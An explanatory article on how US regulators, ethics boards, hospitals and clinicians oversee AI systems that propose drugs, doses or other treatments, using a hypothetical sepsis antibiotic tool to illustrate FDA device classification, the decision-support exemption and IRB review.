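# Human oversight and governance of AI systems that plan medical or biological interventions

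## What these systems do and who oversees them

An intervention-planning system is an AI system that proposes an action on a person's body, such as a drug, a dose, an operation or an engineered therapy. Such systems range from software that lists treatment options for a doctor to insulin pumps that change a dose every few minutes without anyone's approval. Human oversight means the arrangements that let a person understand, correct, refuse or stop what such a system proposes or does. Ethics committees, product regulators, hospitals and licensed clinicians judged new treatments long before software could propose them, and they remain the main checks between a system's output and a patient.

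The definition excludes much of what people call medical AI. Software that transcribes consultations, schedules beds or marks suspicious spots on scans may affect care considerably, but it does not propose doing anything to the patient.

### Informing, recommending and acting

For oversight, the most important difference between systems is how much of the decision they leave to a person.

A system that informs gives a clinician facts or options and leaves the choice open. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, has authorized software from the startup Clairity that estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from a mammogram alone. A risk estimate by itself is a borderline case because it doesn't specify an action to carry out. If the same software listed preventive drugs beside the estimate, it would be planning an intervention.

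Some systems recommend a single course of action. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc describes a phone app that gives insulin instructions directly to adults with type 2 diabetes, under their clinician's treatment plan. According to the law firm Steptoe, a language model handles the conversation, but a fixed algorithm calculates the dose.

A system that acts carries out its own proposal. Control-IQ, the software in an insulin pump made by Tandem Diabetes Care, raises and lowers the flow of insulin through the day based on readings from a glucose sensor, and no one approves each change. Although some people would not call its control algorithm AI, it is the clearest example in routine use of software that doses a patient by itself. A pilot in Utah extends the idea to doctors' work by having software renew some prescriptions.

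The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national agencies, drew similar lines some years ago. It sorts medical software by whether its output informs clinical management, drives it, or treats or diagnoses. Software that drives clinical management includes not only software that makes recommendations but also software that detects early signs of a disease, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The forum also considers the seriousness of the patient's condition. In the grid that appears in the FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device*, software for a critical condition falls in category II if it informs care, III if it drives care, and IV if it treats or diagnoses. Software that informs or drives care for a minor condition falls in category I.

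The FDA proposed a finer scale in August 2026, in a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (models that produce text or other content). *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists the four steps: non-directive, action-directing, action-taking under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous. The last two divide what is here called acting. A second axis measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. The FDA wants both axes because equally autonomous systems can differ in their consequences. According to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by Innolitics, a consultancy that builds such devices for clients, advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low and advice on adjusting a daily insulin dose ranks high, though both are only advice. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously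 starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

The line between informing and recommending is blurry. A list of five antibiotics with one in bold at the top is effectively a recommendation. The FDA's staff seem aware of this. According to Innolitics, they would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would make no difference. They would also test whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can drift into telling someone what to do. None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the web page that accompanies the paper, describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance.

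### A sepsis system in three versions

An invented case of sepsis shows the differences. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors who suspect it usually have to choose an antibiotic quickly, before the laboratory has identified the microbe, so they make an informed guess. A drug that targets too few kinds of bacteria may fail to treat the infection, one that targets more than necessary encourages resistance, and a wrong dose can injure the kidneys or be ineffective.

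Suppose a company builds software that reads the record of a hospital patient with suspected sepsis and proposes an antibiotic and a dose. No such product is meant here, and its three versions are equally hypothetical:

- Version A lists several antibiotics, each with a dose and the reasons for and against it. The doctor picks one, or none.
- Version B gives one instruction: this drug, at this dose. The doctor accepts or rejects it.
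- Version C places the order itself, and the order goes through unless someone stops it.

All three versions could use the same model. They differ in what happens when the doctor is busy with another patient. Under A and B, nothing happens, which is dangerous because delay in treating sepsis can kill. Under C, the patient gets a drug quickly, but it may be the wrong one. All three versions therefore carry risk, though C depends far more on the software being right. On the international grid, sepsis would surely count as critical, so the three versions would most naturally fall into categories II, III and IV.

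### The four checks

A commercial system that goes the whole distance meets four checks before its output reaches a patient.

The first is the research ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in US rules, which must approve research on people before it starts. If the company wants to test version B on real patients against ordinary care, the board's members read the study plan and vote to approve it, demand changes or turn it down. Federal regulations in the eCFR require a majority of members to be present for the vote, including at least one whose main concerns lie outside science. Members consider whether the design exposes patients to unnecessary risk, and whether the remaining risk is reasonable given the potential benefits to patients and medical knowledge.

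The rules, as published by the US government's printer (GPO, 2020), also limit what the board may weigh. Members should count only the risks that come from the research, not those of treatment the patients would have received anyway. They should also set aside the possible long-range effects of applying the study's findings. For example, if version B favours broad-spectrum antibiotics and a thousand hospitals adopt it, the harm from antibiotic resistance could be considerable, but on a natural reading of the rule the board should not count it.

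Nor does a board see work that is not research. NIH's *Research Involving Super Intelligence*, guidance from the US National Institutes of Health, ties the need for review to the legal definitions of human subjects research and of a clinical investigation. A hospital that switches on a finished product as part of ordinary care will usually meet neither definition. (The odd title reflects a change of vocabulary. Some US government pages now write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence", following an executive order of 29 September 2026. As MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains, the new term covers the same technologies, and agencies need not revise older documents.)

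Pre-market review comes next. A regulator or certified body examines a product before its maker may sell it. In the United States, the FDA's device centre reviews medical software. Its reviewers use a file the maker submits to judge the product against its intended use, which is the purpose the maker states for it. They can refuse permission to sell it for that purpose.

UpDoc, for example, sought clearance by arguing that its app was substantially equivalent to an older insulin-dosing product, the d-Nav System. The FDA agreed after examining the software documentation, hazard analysis, cybersecurity measures and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app without dangerous mistakes. The "Clinical Studies" section of the FDA summary contains only the words "Not applicable". This is partly understandable because the clinician's own plan sets the adjustment rule and the maximum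 dose, but the summary lists no trial in which patients using UpDoc did better, or no worse, than others.

FDA reviewers never see the individual patient or the ward, and much health software never reaches them. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) says the agency regulates only a subset of the AI applications in health care. Some products do not meet the legal definition of a device. For some that do, the FDA has announced that it will not enforce the requirements, a policy called enforcement discretion. The agency then expects neither an application nor a registration from the maker (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025).

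A system's role therefore matters before anyone has tested it. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, told an interviewer that companies whose software is "simply providing information" could do so without FDA regulation, as long as they did not claim it was medical grade, Medical Device Network reported. Version A has the best chance of avoiding review on these grounds, though the legal tests are stricter than his remark suggests. The August discussion paper does not settle the matter. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an alert from the law firm Covington, points out that the agency ranked functions by risk without explaining which of them are devices.

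Even when a product is legal to sell, each hospital decides whether to install it. Depending on the hospital, approval may come from the committee that governs drugs and treatment protocols, the information technology department, a newer committee for AI, or a single executive. They can check things that a national regulator cannot, such as whether the software reads the hospital's records correctly, whether its proposals suit the bacteria common on the wards, and who will respond to it overnight. They can decline to buy the system, confine it to one unit, insist on a different version from the one the company offers, or switch it off later. However, they seldom see the maker's training data, and they cannot see when a junior doctor consults a chatbot on a private phone.

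Sign-off is the last check and the only one that concerns a particular patient. A licensed clinician approves a single recommendation before anyone carries it out. The doctor reviewing version B's instruction can compare it with the chart and with what they know about the patient, such as a penicillin allergy that a daughter mentioned an hour ago and nobody recorded. The doctor can then accept, alter or refuse the instruction. However, the doctor cannot tell from one case how often the system errs in similar patients. Sign-off also misses patients for whom the software proposed nothing, because there is no recommendation to approve.

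Version C has no sign-off in this sense, only an opportunity to interrupt. UpDoc falls between the two. The clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose, and the app then issues instructions within those limits. The clinician has therefore approved the dosing policy, but no one approves the individual doses.

### Why the checks are separate

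These four checks developed separately in response to different failures, and each still reflects the problem that led to it.

Research ethics grew out of the abuse of research subjects. In 1947, American judges at Nuremberg, ruling on doctors who had experimented on concentration-camp prisoners, set out ten conditions for acceptable experiments, beginning with the subject's voluntary consent. The World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964 and added review by an independent committee in 1975. In the United States, the scandal over the Tuskegee study led Congress to create a commission on research ethics. The Public Health Service had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease. The commission based its 1979 Belmont Report on respect for persons, beneficence and justice.

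The commission also distinguished research, which is meant to produce general knowledge, from practice, which is meant to help an individual patient. This is why a board may closely examine a trial of version B but have no say once a hospital adopts the same software for everyone.

Product law has different origins. In 1937 a company sold an antibacterial syrup dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than a hundred Americans died. The next year Congress required makers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad, Congress also required proof that a drug was effective. It introduced systematic review of medical devices in 1976, after injuries from the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive. These laws suit products with a fixed purpose that a reviewer can examine once and expect to change little. They leave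 the practice of medicine, including the choice of treatment for a given patient, largely to doctors and the states that license them.

Licensing regulates the practitioner and presupposes a person who has trained, passed examinations and can lose the right to practise. Britain set up a national medical register in 1858, and the US Supreme Court upheld a state's power to license doctors in 1889. Hospitals later became responsible for patients as well. In Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital (1965), an Illinois court held that a hospital owed its patients a duty of care in addition to any duty their doctors owed them.

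Research ethics and product regulation were not designed for software that chooses a treatment. Such software is a product that performs part of a doctor's job, so it falls under both but fits neither very well. People in both fields are now trying to adapt. The MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), developed with the review company WCG, offers ethics boards a decision tree for working out which regulations apply, along with guidance for each stage of a system's development.

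Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering a "competency-based approach" to generative AI devices, loosely inspired by the credentialing of human clinicians. Lenz traces the approach to medical training, licensure, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting.

The analogy is partly apt, because examiners can't test a doctor on every case the doctor will meet, and open-ended software can't be tested on every case either. But a medical licence also makes its holder answerable to a disciplinary board, and it is unclear whether the company, the hospital or the doctor who clicked "accept" would be answerable for version B. The FDA has also left open whether its existing legal powers would allow the approach, and is taking comments until 19 October 2026.

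## Working out which rules apply to a system

A competency-based scheme may be years away. For now, a company with a new intervention-planning system has to determine whether its software is legally a medical device. If it isn't, the FDA doesn't review it, and in routine care only the hospital and the clinician are left to judge it.

US law defines a device broadly, covering articles intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. Software that proposes an antibiotic clearly fits. But in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed five kinds of software function from the definition. The FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024) lists them: administrative support, encouragement of a healthy lifestyle, electronic patient records, the transfer and display of test results, and some clinical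 decision support. Clinical decision support is software that gives a health professional information or recommendations about a patient's care. Most makers of intervention-planning systems would like to use its exemption, which is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

The exemption applies to functions, not whole products, so one program can contain a regulated function alongside an unregulated one. For each function, a maker can work through five questions in order:

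1. What is the intended use? A function with no medical purpose is not a device, and the FDA mostly leaves alone those that only encourage healthy habits.
2. Who receives the output? The decision-support exemption covers software for health professionals only.
3. What data does it analyse? Medical images and streams of sensor readings rule the exemption out.
4. Can the recipient check the basis of the recommendation, and is there time to do so? If not, the function is a device.
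5. Does the software act, or tell the professional what to do? If so it is a device, though the FDA tolerates some software that gives a single recommendation.

### Intended use

A company has considerable control over its product's intended use because it writes the labels and advertisements, but it can't simply pick a convenient purpose. The federal regulation, reproduced in the eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), defines intended use as the "objective intent" of the people responsible for the labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from their claims, the product's design, or how they distribute it. Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer* (2021) reports that when the agency amended the rule in 2021, it explained that design can help show whether a product is a device at all. For example, if a program uses a patient's weight and kidney function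 to produce a dose in milligrams, a label saying "for education only" would be hard to believe.

If a firm knows that people use its product for a purpose it never advertised, the FDA can treat that knowledge as evidence that the firm intends that use. But if a device is already lawfully on the market, the firm's knowledge that clinicians use it for an unapproved purpose is not enough by itself. A reseller can also create a new intended use. For example, a distributor that sold a general-purpose writing program to clinics as a prescribing aid would have to supply labelling for that use.

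### The four criteria

Decision support software falls outside the device definition only if it meets all four criteria in the statute. The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that does not bind companies or the agency. Innolitics' transcript, *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), contains the agency's many worked examples.

Under Criterion 1, the software must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body. A program that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry results and suggests several intravenous fluids meets the criterion. A program that analyses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings for signs of deterioration does not, even if it takes them from the patient's record, because measurements repeated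 this often form a pattern. The FDA concedes that there is a continuum between individual results and patterns. It treats a series of tests for troponin (a blood marker of heart damage) over 24 hours as a pattern, so software that analyses ordinary laboratory results can also fail the criterion if the results come often enough.

Criterion 2 requires the software to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines and published studies. A program passes if a doctor enters the result of an FDA-authorized gene test for lung cancer and the program lists the approved drugs that match. A program that instead reads a file of the patient's genetic variants from a sequencing machine and recommends drugs fails both this criterion and the data criterion. The biology may be the same, but in the first case an authorized test has already turned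 the raw signal into a finding.

Criterion 3 requires the software to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The FDA interprets this to mean that the software must not replace or direct the professional's judgment. Software that produces a ranked list of treatments for a patient with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) meets the criterion, but software that scores a radiologist's report on a suspected stroke and indicates whether to start a particular drug does not.

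Criterion 4 requires that the professional be able to independently review the basis of the recommendation, so that the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on the software. One program that passes ranks chemotherapy drugs, supplies the full studies with a note on the strength of each, and identifies the studies closest to the patient's case. A similar program for depression fails because it doesn't supply the full studies or identify the closest matches.

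Software for patients cannot qualify for the exemption from device regulation, however well it explains its recommendations. The statute requires that the recommendation go to "a health care professional" who can review its basis. The FDA defines this group broadly, including nurses, pharmacists and social workers, but not patients or their relatives. Software that helps people with diabetes calculate a mealtime insulin dose is therefore a device. It might require clearance even if software that does the same calculation for doctors is exempt.

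Software that fails the criteria doesn't always go through review, because the FDA leaves some patient software alone under other policies. Covington notes that drafts of the guidance before 2022 proposed such leniency for certain consumer decision support software, but the final 2022 and 2026 versions left it out. The current guidance also refers makers to an international document on clinical evaluation, although JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the FDA withdrew its own version of that document on 7 January.

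### What changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 without first asking for public comment. On 29 January it replaced that version with an almost identical one. The new version's history note describes a minor correction that deletes a reference to time-critical decisions on two pages.

The most important change concerns software that offers a single recommendation. In 2022 the FDA classed software that gave a "single, specific, selected output" as a device (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*). The agency has now dropped that sentence. The FDA will exercise enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. One example is software that recommends a specific approved antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.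 If the software also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, the FDA would regulate it.

Lawyers have described this change in two ways. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* treats single-recommendation software as something that can now count as a non-device. Gonzalez and Newberger, like Covington, read it as software that still fails the recommendation criterion but that the FDA has decided to leave alone. The text of the guidance supports the second reading. The difference matters to companies because the FDA could withdraw its leniency without a change in the statute.

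Covington also points out that the FDA never defines "clinically appropriate". The agency's own examples suggest a loose reading. One involves antibiotics, though many infections respond to more than one. Another is a score for the risk of future heart trouble, which isn't a choice between treatments. In 2022 the FDA said that such risk scores failed the recommendation criterion.

The FDA's 2022 guidance excluded time-critical decisions under the recommendation criterion, and critics objected that the statute contains no such limit. The FDA now addresses these decisions under the independent review criterion, on the grounds that a professional facing "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" is unlikely to have time to check how the software reached its recommendation. Gonzalez and Newberger noticed that one reference to time remained under the recommendation criterion, and the correction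 of 29 January appears to have removed it. The worked examples at the end of the guidance still cite both criteria against urgent software.

In practice, software for urgent decisions remains a device. It doesn't qualify for the leniency towards single recommendations either, because that depends on meeting the independent-review criterion. Software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours is a device, while software that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant qualifies for leniency. The guidance gives no cut-off between them, so nobody outside the FDA can tell where urgency begins.

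The third change affects what a maker should show the clinician. The FDA still recommends stating the purpose, users and patients; listing the inputs; explaining in plain language how the maker built and tested the algorithm, including the data and the study results; and giving details of the particular case, such as missing values. But the maker may now summarise its approach "at a level of detail appropriate" to the user, and should put the most relevant information first to avoid overload. Gonzalez and Newberger, who thought the 2022 demands nearly impossible to meet, welcome this as helpful to companies with complex or proprietary algorithms. A busy doctor may also find a short explanation more useful, though it could leave a sceptical doctor with less to check.

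### The general wellness policy

On 6 January the FDA also revised its policy on products that promote healthy living. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a low-risk product qualifies if its maker intends it only for general wellness. It may claim to help with things like sleep, fitness, stress or weight. It may also mention a chronic disease, but only to explain that a healthy habit "may help to reduce the risk of" the disease or "may help living well with" it. According to CRS's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, the statute excludes software that makes only the general claims, while products that mention a disease depend on enforcement discretion.

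The main change is that a wristband sensor may now report blood pressure as a wellness measure if the maker has validated the values and makes no medical claims. The FDA had previously argued, in a warning letter to the wearables company WHOOP, that blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing disease. Gonzalez and Newberger write that the new policy "guts" that letter. A glucose monitor with microneedles still doesn't qualify, because it pierces the skin.

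Anything that guides treatment is also excluded, so a system that proposes a drug or a dose can't use this route, though one that proposes exercise or an earlier bedtime can. A wristband is allowed to suggest that seeing a professional could be helpful, but it can't call the reading abnormal or name a disease. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this restriction to confuse people.

The FDA does not intend to check whether products covered by the policy are devices, and it won't enforce the requirements for review before sale, registration, manufacturing quality or injury reports. The agency says that inclusion in the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective. A maker's own tests can be enough to validate a blood pressure reading, and the FDA does not have to review them first. Someone with high blood pressure could still skip a pill because of a reassuring reading from a wrist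 device, whatever the product's intended use.

### Classifying the sepsis system

Version A of the sepsis system, which lists several antibiotics with reasons, is most likely a device. A doctor who suspects sepsis has to choose quickly, and the FDA does not accept that anyone can properly review the software's reasoning under that pressure. Version A otherwise resembles the software Congress meant to exempt, because it gives a doctor options and explains them. The FDA's examples of acceptable software include a similar list of treatment orders for adults with symptoms of pneumonia.

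The nearest example of a regulated product is an alarm that detects sepsis, whereas version A is used when a doctor already suspects it. The company could object on the basis of this difference, but it doesn't make the choice of drug any less urgent.

Version B gives one instruction, so it fails the recommendation criterion too. The FDA's example of software that recommends a specific antibiotic, which the company might cite, includes no sign of an emergency, and several drugs are usually defensible before the laboratory has identified the microbe. Version C places the order itself, which replaces the doctor's judgment instead of supporting it, so no explanation would bring it within the exemption.

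Now suppose the company offers version A for the slower decision of which tablets a stable patient should take home once the laboratory has identified the microbe. This discharge tool would probably be exempt if it displayed its sources, inputs and test results. Any one of the following changes would alter that conclusion.

| Change to the discharge tool | Likely result |
|---|---|
| It names one drug instead of a list | Legally a device, but the FDA would not enforce the rules if only one drug is clinically appropriate |
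| It also analyses hourly heart rate readings | Device, because repeated readings form a pattern |
| It hides which facts in the record it used | Device, because the doctor cannot review the basis |
| It sends the list to the patient's phone | Device, because the patient is not a health professional |
| Its advertisements claim that it detects early sepsis | Device, because the claim gives it an urgent diagnostic purpose |
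| It sends the prescription to the pharmacy by itself | Device, because it acts in the doctor's place |

Adding the advertising claim changes the result even if the code stays the same. Reversing the result by removing a claim is harder. Deleting the word "sepsis" from version A's brochure would probably not change the result if the software still opened from the emergency department's sepsis screen, because the FDA can use design and circumstances as evidence of intent.

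These answers apply to the United States, and European law classifies software differently. Device status establishes only that the FDA's rules apply, while the amount of evidence the company needs depends on the submission route.

### Whether visible reasons prevent reliance

The exemption is based on the assumption that a clinician who can inspect the reasons for a recommendation will not rely mainly on the software. The statute doesn't require anyone to show that this is true. The test is what the maker intends, so a product could qualify even if most doctors accepted the first suggestion without opening the explanation. In its guidance, the FDA says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases".

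The FDA itself doubts that clinicians will check a system's output when time is short. It argues that urgency worsens automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Cooley objects that the FDA supports this point with a single 2004 paper from an aerospace institute. Researchers have since tested automation bias directly on clinicians, and their experiments are relevant to every form of sign-off. Even if the FDA is right about emergencies, urgency isn't the only reason people don't check. A family doctor with forty patients to see may face no emergency all day and still have no time to read the studies behind a ranked list.

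Large language models add another difficulty, because nothing guarantees that a model's explanation describes what led to its recommendation. A program that matches patients to a guideline can show the actual rule it used to recommend a drug. A language model generates its explanation as plausible text, the way it generates everything else. Suppose a model recommends a broad-spectrum antibiotic because such drugs are common in its training data, but gives the patient's recent hospital stay as the reason. The doctor could confirm every sentence of that explanation without having reviewed the real basis for the recommendation.

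Doctors can judge a model's recommendation on its merits, as they do a colleague's advice, without seeing what prompted it. If the guideline it cites exists and the patient fits it, the recommendation may be sound whatever produced it. I expect this to work fairly well when the model cites a source that the doctor can open. It works badly for omissions, because a persuasive argument for one drug may give no hint of a better drug that the model passed over.

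The FDA's disclosure list helps somewhat, because doctors can use study results to see how often the software is right without relying on the software's own explanations. The agency also expects recommendations to rest on "well-understood and accepted sources", which may be hard to demonstrate for a model trained on miscellaneous text. But Covington notes that the guidance does not address how AI products could meet the criteria. It mentions AI only once, in a list of methods a maker might describe.

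The case for the exemption is strongest for simpler software. Hospitals can get tools that apply new guidelines, and makers can correct errors in them, without waiting for the FDA. Much of this software also does the same job as textbooks and drug-interaction charts, and few people want a federal agency to approve textbooks. *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018), a law-review article, notes that the FDA arguably never had authority over some of the functions Congress exempted, partly because the First Amendment protects speech. According to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, Senator Bill Cassidy objected in April 2024 that the FDA's earlier guidance departed from the Cures Act.

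The FDA's 2024 report on exempt software is weak evidence about treatment advice from language models. Its overall finding of more benefits than risks covers all five exempt categories, including scheduling and billing, and its search for new evidence ended in July 2024. The report also draws partly on adverse event reports, which device law doesn't require makers of non-devices to file. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA has sometimes been too strict with low-risk software, but they question whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety, and they worry about risk scores that nobody has properly validated.

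On balance, the exemption suits software that matches a patient to a published guideline much better than a model that writes its own justification, but the four criteria apply to both in the same way. Congress left some ways to treat them differently. According to the FDA, the exemption does not cover decision support that meets the statutory test for the highest-risk class of devices. The health secretary can also withdraw the exemption from a particular function by formal order, after notice and comment, if they find that the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The secretary would need evidence to make that finding, but the makers of exempt products have no duty to tell the FDA that the products exist.

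## Ethics review of studies on patients

A company may need approval from a research ethics board before it tests software on patients, even if the software is exempt from FDA regulation. The board has authority mainly because the work is research on people, so it can also review products that are not legally medical devices. For some systems that plan interventions, the board is the only body outside the company that examines the software before doctors start using its advice to treat patients.

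US boards mostly apply the Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects, which has no provisions specific to AI. The MRCT Center's framework adapts it by giving reviewers seven questions, with a next step for each answer.

### Seven questions about a proposed study

Suppose the maker of version B, the sepsis system that gives a doctor a single instruction, wants to compare it with ordinary care in three hospitals.

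| Question | What the answers lead to | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the activity research? | If not, the board generally has nothing to review | Yes, because the trial should yield knowledge that applies beyond the three hospitals |
| 2. Does it involve human subjects? | If not, the board generally has nothing to review | Yes, because patients receive drugs on its advice |
| 3. What is the AI's role? | Software that helps to run the study, for example by finding recruits, gets a separate checklist; software that is itself the intervention goes on to question 4 | It is the intervention |
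| 4. What do reviewers know about the AI? | If the study plan is vague, they ask about its stage of development, intended use and validation | They need the company's test results |
| 5. Has anyone analysed the risks? | If the risk is minimal, reviewers record it and go on; if it is more than minimal, the full board must review the study | More than minimal |
| 6. Is the study exempt under the Common Rule? | If so, reviewers record the exemption and usually stop | No |
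| 7. Is the risk to participants more than minimal? | If so, the full board reviews the study; if not, it may qualify for expedited review by one or more experienced members, without a meeting | Full board |

The Common Rule covers systematic investigations designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A hospital that adjusts its own antibiotic reminders to fix a local problem is usually not doing research, but the MRCT Center warns that the work may count as research if the hospital plans to apply the lessons more widely.

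Reviewers often can't get a complete answer to question 4, because companies keep details of their algorithms secret. For version B, they could still reasonably insist on knowing which hospitals supplied the training data, since antibiotic resistance differs from place to place.

The company would probably dispute the answer to question 5. It could argue that patients with sepsis already risk getting the wrong drug, and that a doctor approves every recommendation. This argument has some merit, because boards should count only the risks that the research adds. But the trial adds the risk that the software may lead a doctor to abandon a good choice. In sepsis that mistake can kill, so the risk is far greater than those of daily life or a routine examination, the legal standard for minimal risk.

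The questions are less suited to this kind of product because they rely on Common Rule definitions, and the framework covers the FDA's rules only later. A reviewer might stop at question 2 because the researchers have removed all names from their data. NIH warns that this can be a mistake, because FDA regulations do not distinguish identifiable from de-identified data. NIH interprets the regulations as requiring review of a study that uses machine learning on human data to detect who may develop a disease, even while the researchers are still training the model.

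### Permission to test an unapproved device

The FDA has not authorized Version B, so its maker needs an investigational device exemption (IDE) to test it on people. How the maker gets one depends on whether the device poses a significant risk.

The FDA's device regulations define a significant-risk device as one with the potential for serious harm to a participant's health, safety or welfare. The definition includes implants, products that sustain life, and products of substantial importance in treating disease, if they have that potential. To study such a device, the company must apply to both the FDA and the ethics board. If the board approves and the FDA does not object, the study can start 30 days after the FDA receives the application.

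A company with a lower-risk device needs the board's approval and must follow a shorter set of rules on consent, monitoring, labelling and records. The law then treats it as having an investigational device exemption (IDE), so it doesn't need to apply to the FDA for one.

The company first judges whether the study poses a significant risk and explains its judgment to the board. If the board disagrees, the company must report the board's finding to the FDA within five working days. The FDA makes the final decision if asked. But if the company and the board both underestimate the risk, the agency may never hear of the study. Boards with little knowledge of software therefore help decide whether specialist regulators review it.

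Version B is very likely a significant-risk device, because choosing the antibiotic is of substantial importance in treating sepsis and a bad choice can be fatal. The discharge tool for stable patients would need no IDE as long as it stayed outside the device definition. (An unapproved drug or gene therapy designed with AI requires a different filing, the investigational new drug application, and sometimes a biosafety committee's approval.)

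### Three stages of development

The University of Washington reviews AI development in three stages, under guidance for its medical school that took effect in August 2025. A board that had to consider a model's whole future at once would mostly be guessing. The university adapted the approach from the MRCT Center and from a white paper whose journal version is Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026), *Streamlining IRB Review of AI Human Subjects Research (AIHSR)*.

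| Stage | What researchers do | Effect on care | Usual review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Build and explore a model, mostly with existing data | None allowed; results may not go to records, patients or clinicians for use in care | Expedited |
| Translation | Test the model's performance and look for risks | None allowed | Expedited, generally with AI experts |
| Deployment | Use a validated model in a clinical study | Possible | More often the full board, generally with AI experts |

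Researchers get approval for one stage at a time. To start the next stage, they have to submit a new application or amend the old one, and include an updated form about the AI. Approval of a harmless data study therefore doesn't cover a trial on patients.

The translation stage can include shadow testing, which means running a system on live cases while hiding its output from those who treat the patients. *Aligning U.S. IRBs with Emerging EU AI Research Standards* (techinhsr, 2026), a newsletter on research oversight, describes this stage as testing outputs against human outcomes without influencing decisions. For version B, researchers could record the drug the software would have chosen, then wait for the laboratory to identify the microbe and report which drugs work against it. They would learn how often the software's choice would not have worked, and could compare that with the doctors'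 record.

Shadow testing, in which doctors don't see the software's output, is less informative for treatment than for diagnosis. Researchers can check a predicted heart attack by waiting to see whether it happens. But if the software proposes a different dose from the one the patient received, they can't observe what the proposed dose would have done to that patient's kidneys. They also can't learn how doctors would respond to the recommendation.

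A shadow test also needs a plan for emergencies. Suppose a researcher notices that the software has flagged an allergy the ward overlooked. The rule against affecting care suggests that the researcher should stay silent, which would be hard to defend if the patient died. The MRCT Center's questions on deployment include whether participants should receive clinically relevant results, and a board could sensibly ask the same about a shadow test. A researcher who intervened would have to record the case separately, since its outcome would no longer reflect ordinary care.

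Reviewers disagree about how often they need technical experts. Washington generally consults them for both translation and deployment. Chuan Huang, a radiology researcher who reviews AI studies for Emory University's board, would be more selective, though he was giving his own view and not Emory policy (*IRB Review of AI in Medical Research*, 2026). He would usually call in an expert when software influences treatment, acts autonomously, or gives participants unscripted health advice. He sees little need for one when a fixed model analyses old, de-identified data, because errors there are mainly a scientific problem. In either case, the expert only advises the board, which makes the decision.

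Huang's approach reserves scarce experts for the studies most likely to hurt someone. Washington's approach gives them a chance to catch a badly designed validation study before anyone uses its results to justify a trial. For treatment software, the earlier check seems worth the experts' time, because a board considering deployment depends heavily on the validation results.

### Simulated approval and live treatment

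Developers often ask specialists to judge a system's proposals for past cases. The method is cheap and safe, but a Canadian radiotherapy experiment showed that it can overstate how often doctors will choose the system's proposals when treating patients.

Chris McIntosh and colleagues at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto published the experiment in *Nature Medicine* in 2021. A radiotherapy plan specifies how beams will deliver a dose to a tumour while sparing healthy organs. The researchers' software made a plan for each new prostate cancer patient by finding the most similar cases among 99 earlier patients. Oncologists then compared the software's plan with a radiation therapist's, without knowing which was which.

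UHN's *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021), a press release from the hospital network, describes a study of 100 patients in two groups. One group had already been treated, so the oncologist's choice of plan could not affect their treatment, and oncologists chose the AI's plan 83% of the time. The other group was about to start treatment and would receive whichever plan the oncologist chose. For these patients, oncologists chose the AI's plan 61% of the time.

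The blinding casts doubt on the explanation suggested by the press release's title, that the doctors didn't trust AI, although they could have been guessing which plans came from the machine. They may also have looked harder for flaws when a real patient was going to receive the plan, which is closer to one researcher's explanation. The groups contained similar but different patients, so some of the gap could be chance. Whatever the cause, a board that saw only the simulated result would have expected doctors to use the machine's plans much more often than they did.

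Oncologists still preferred the machine plans in most live cases, and by the time of publication the hospital was using them for most of its prostate cancer patients, so the result is not evidence that machine plans are worse. Two of the researchers receive royalties from the company RaySearch for related technology.

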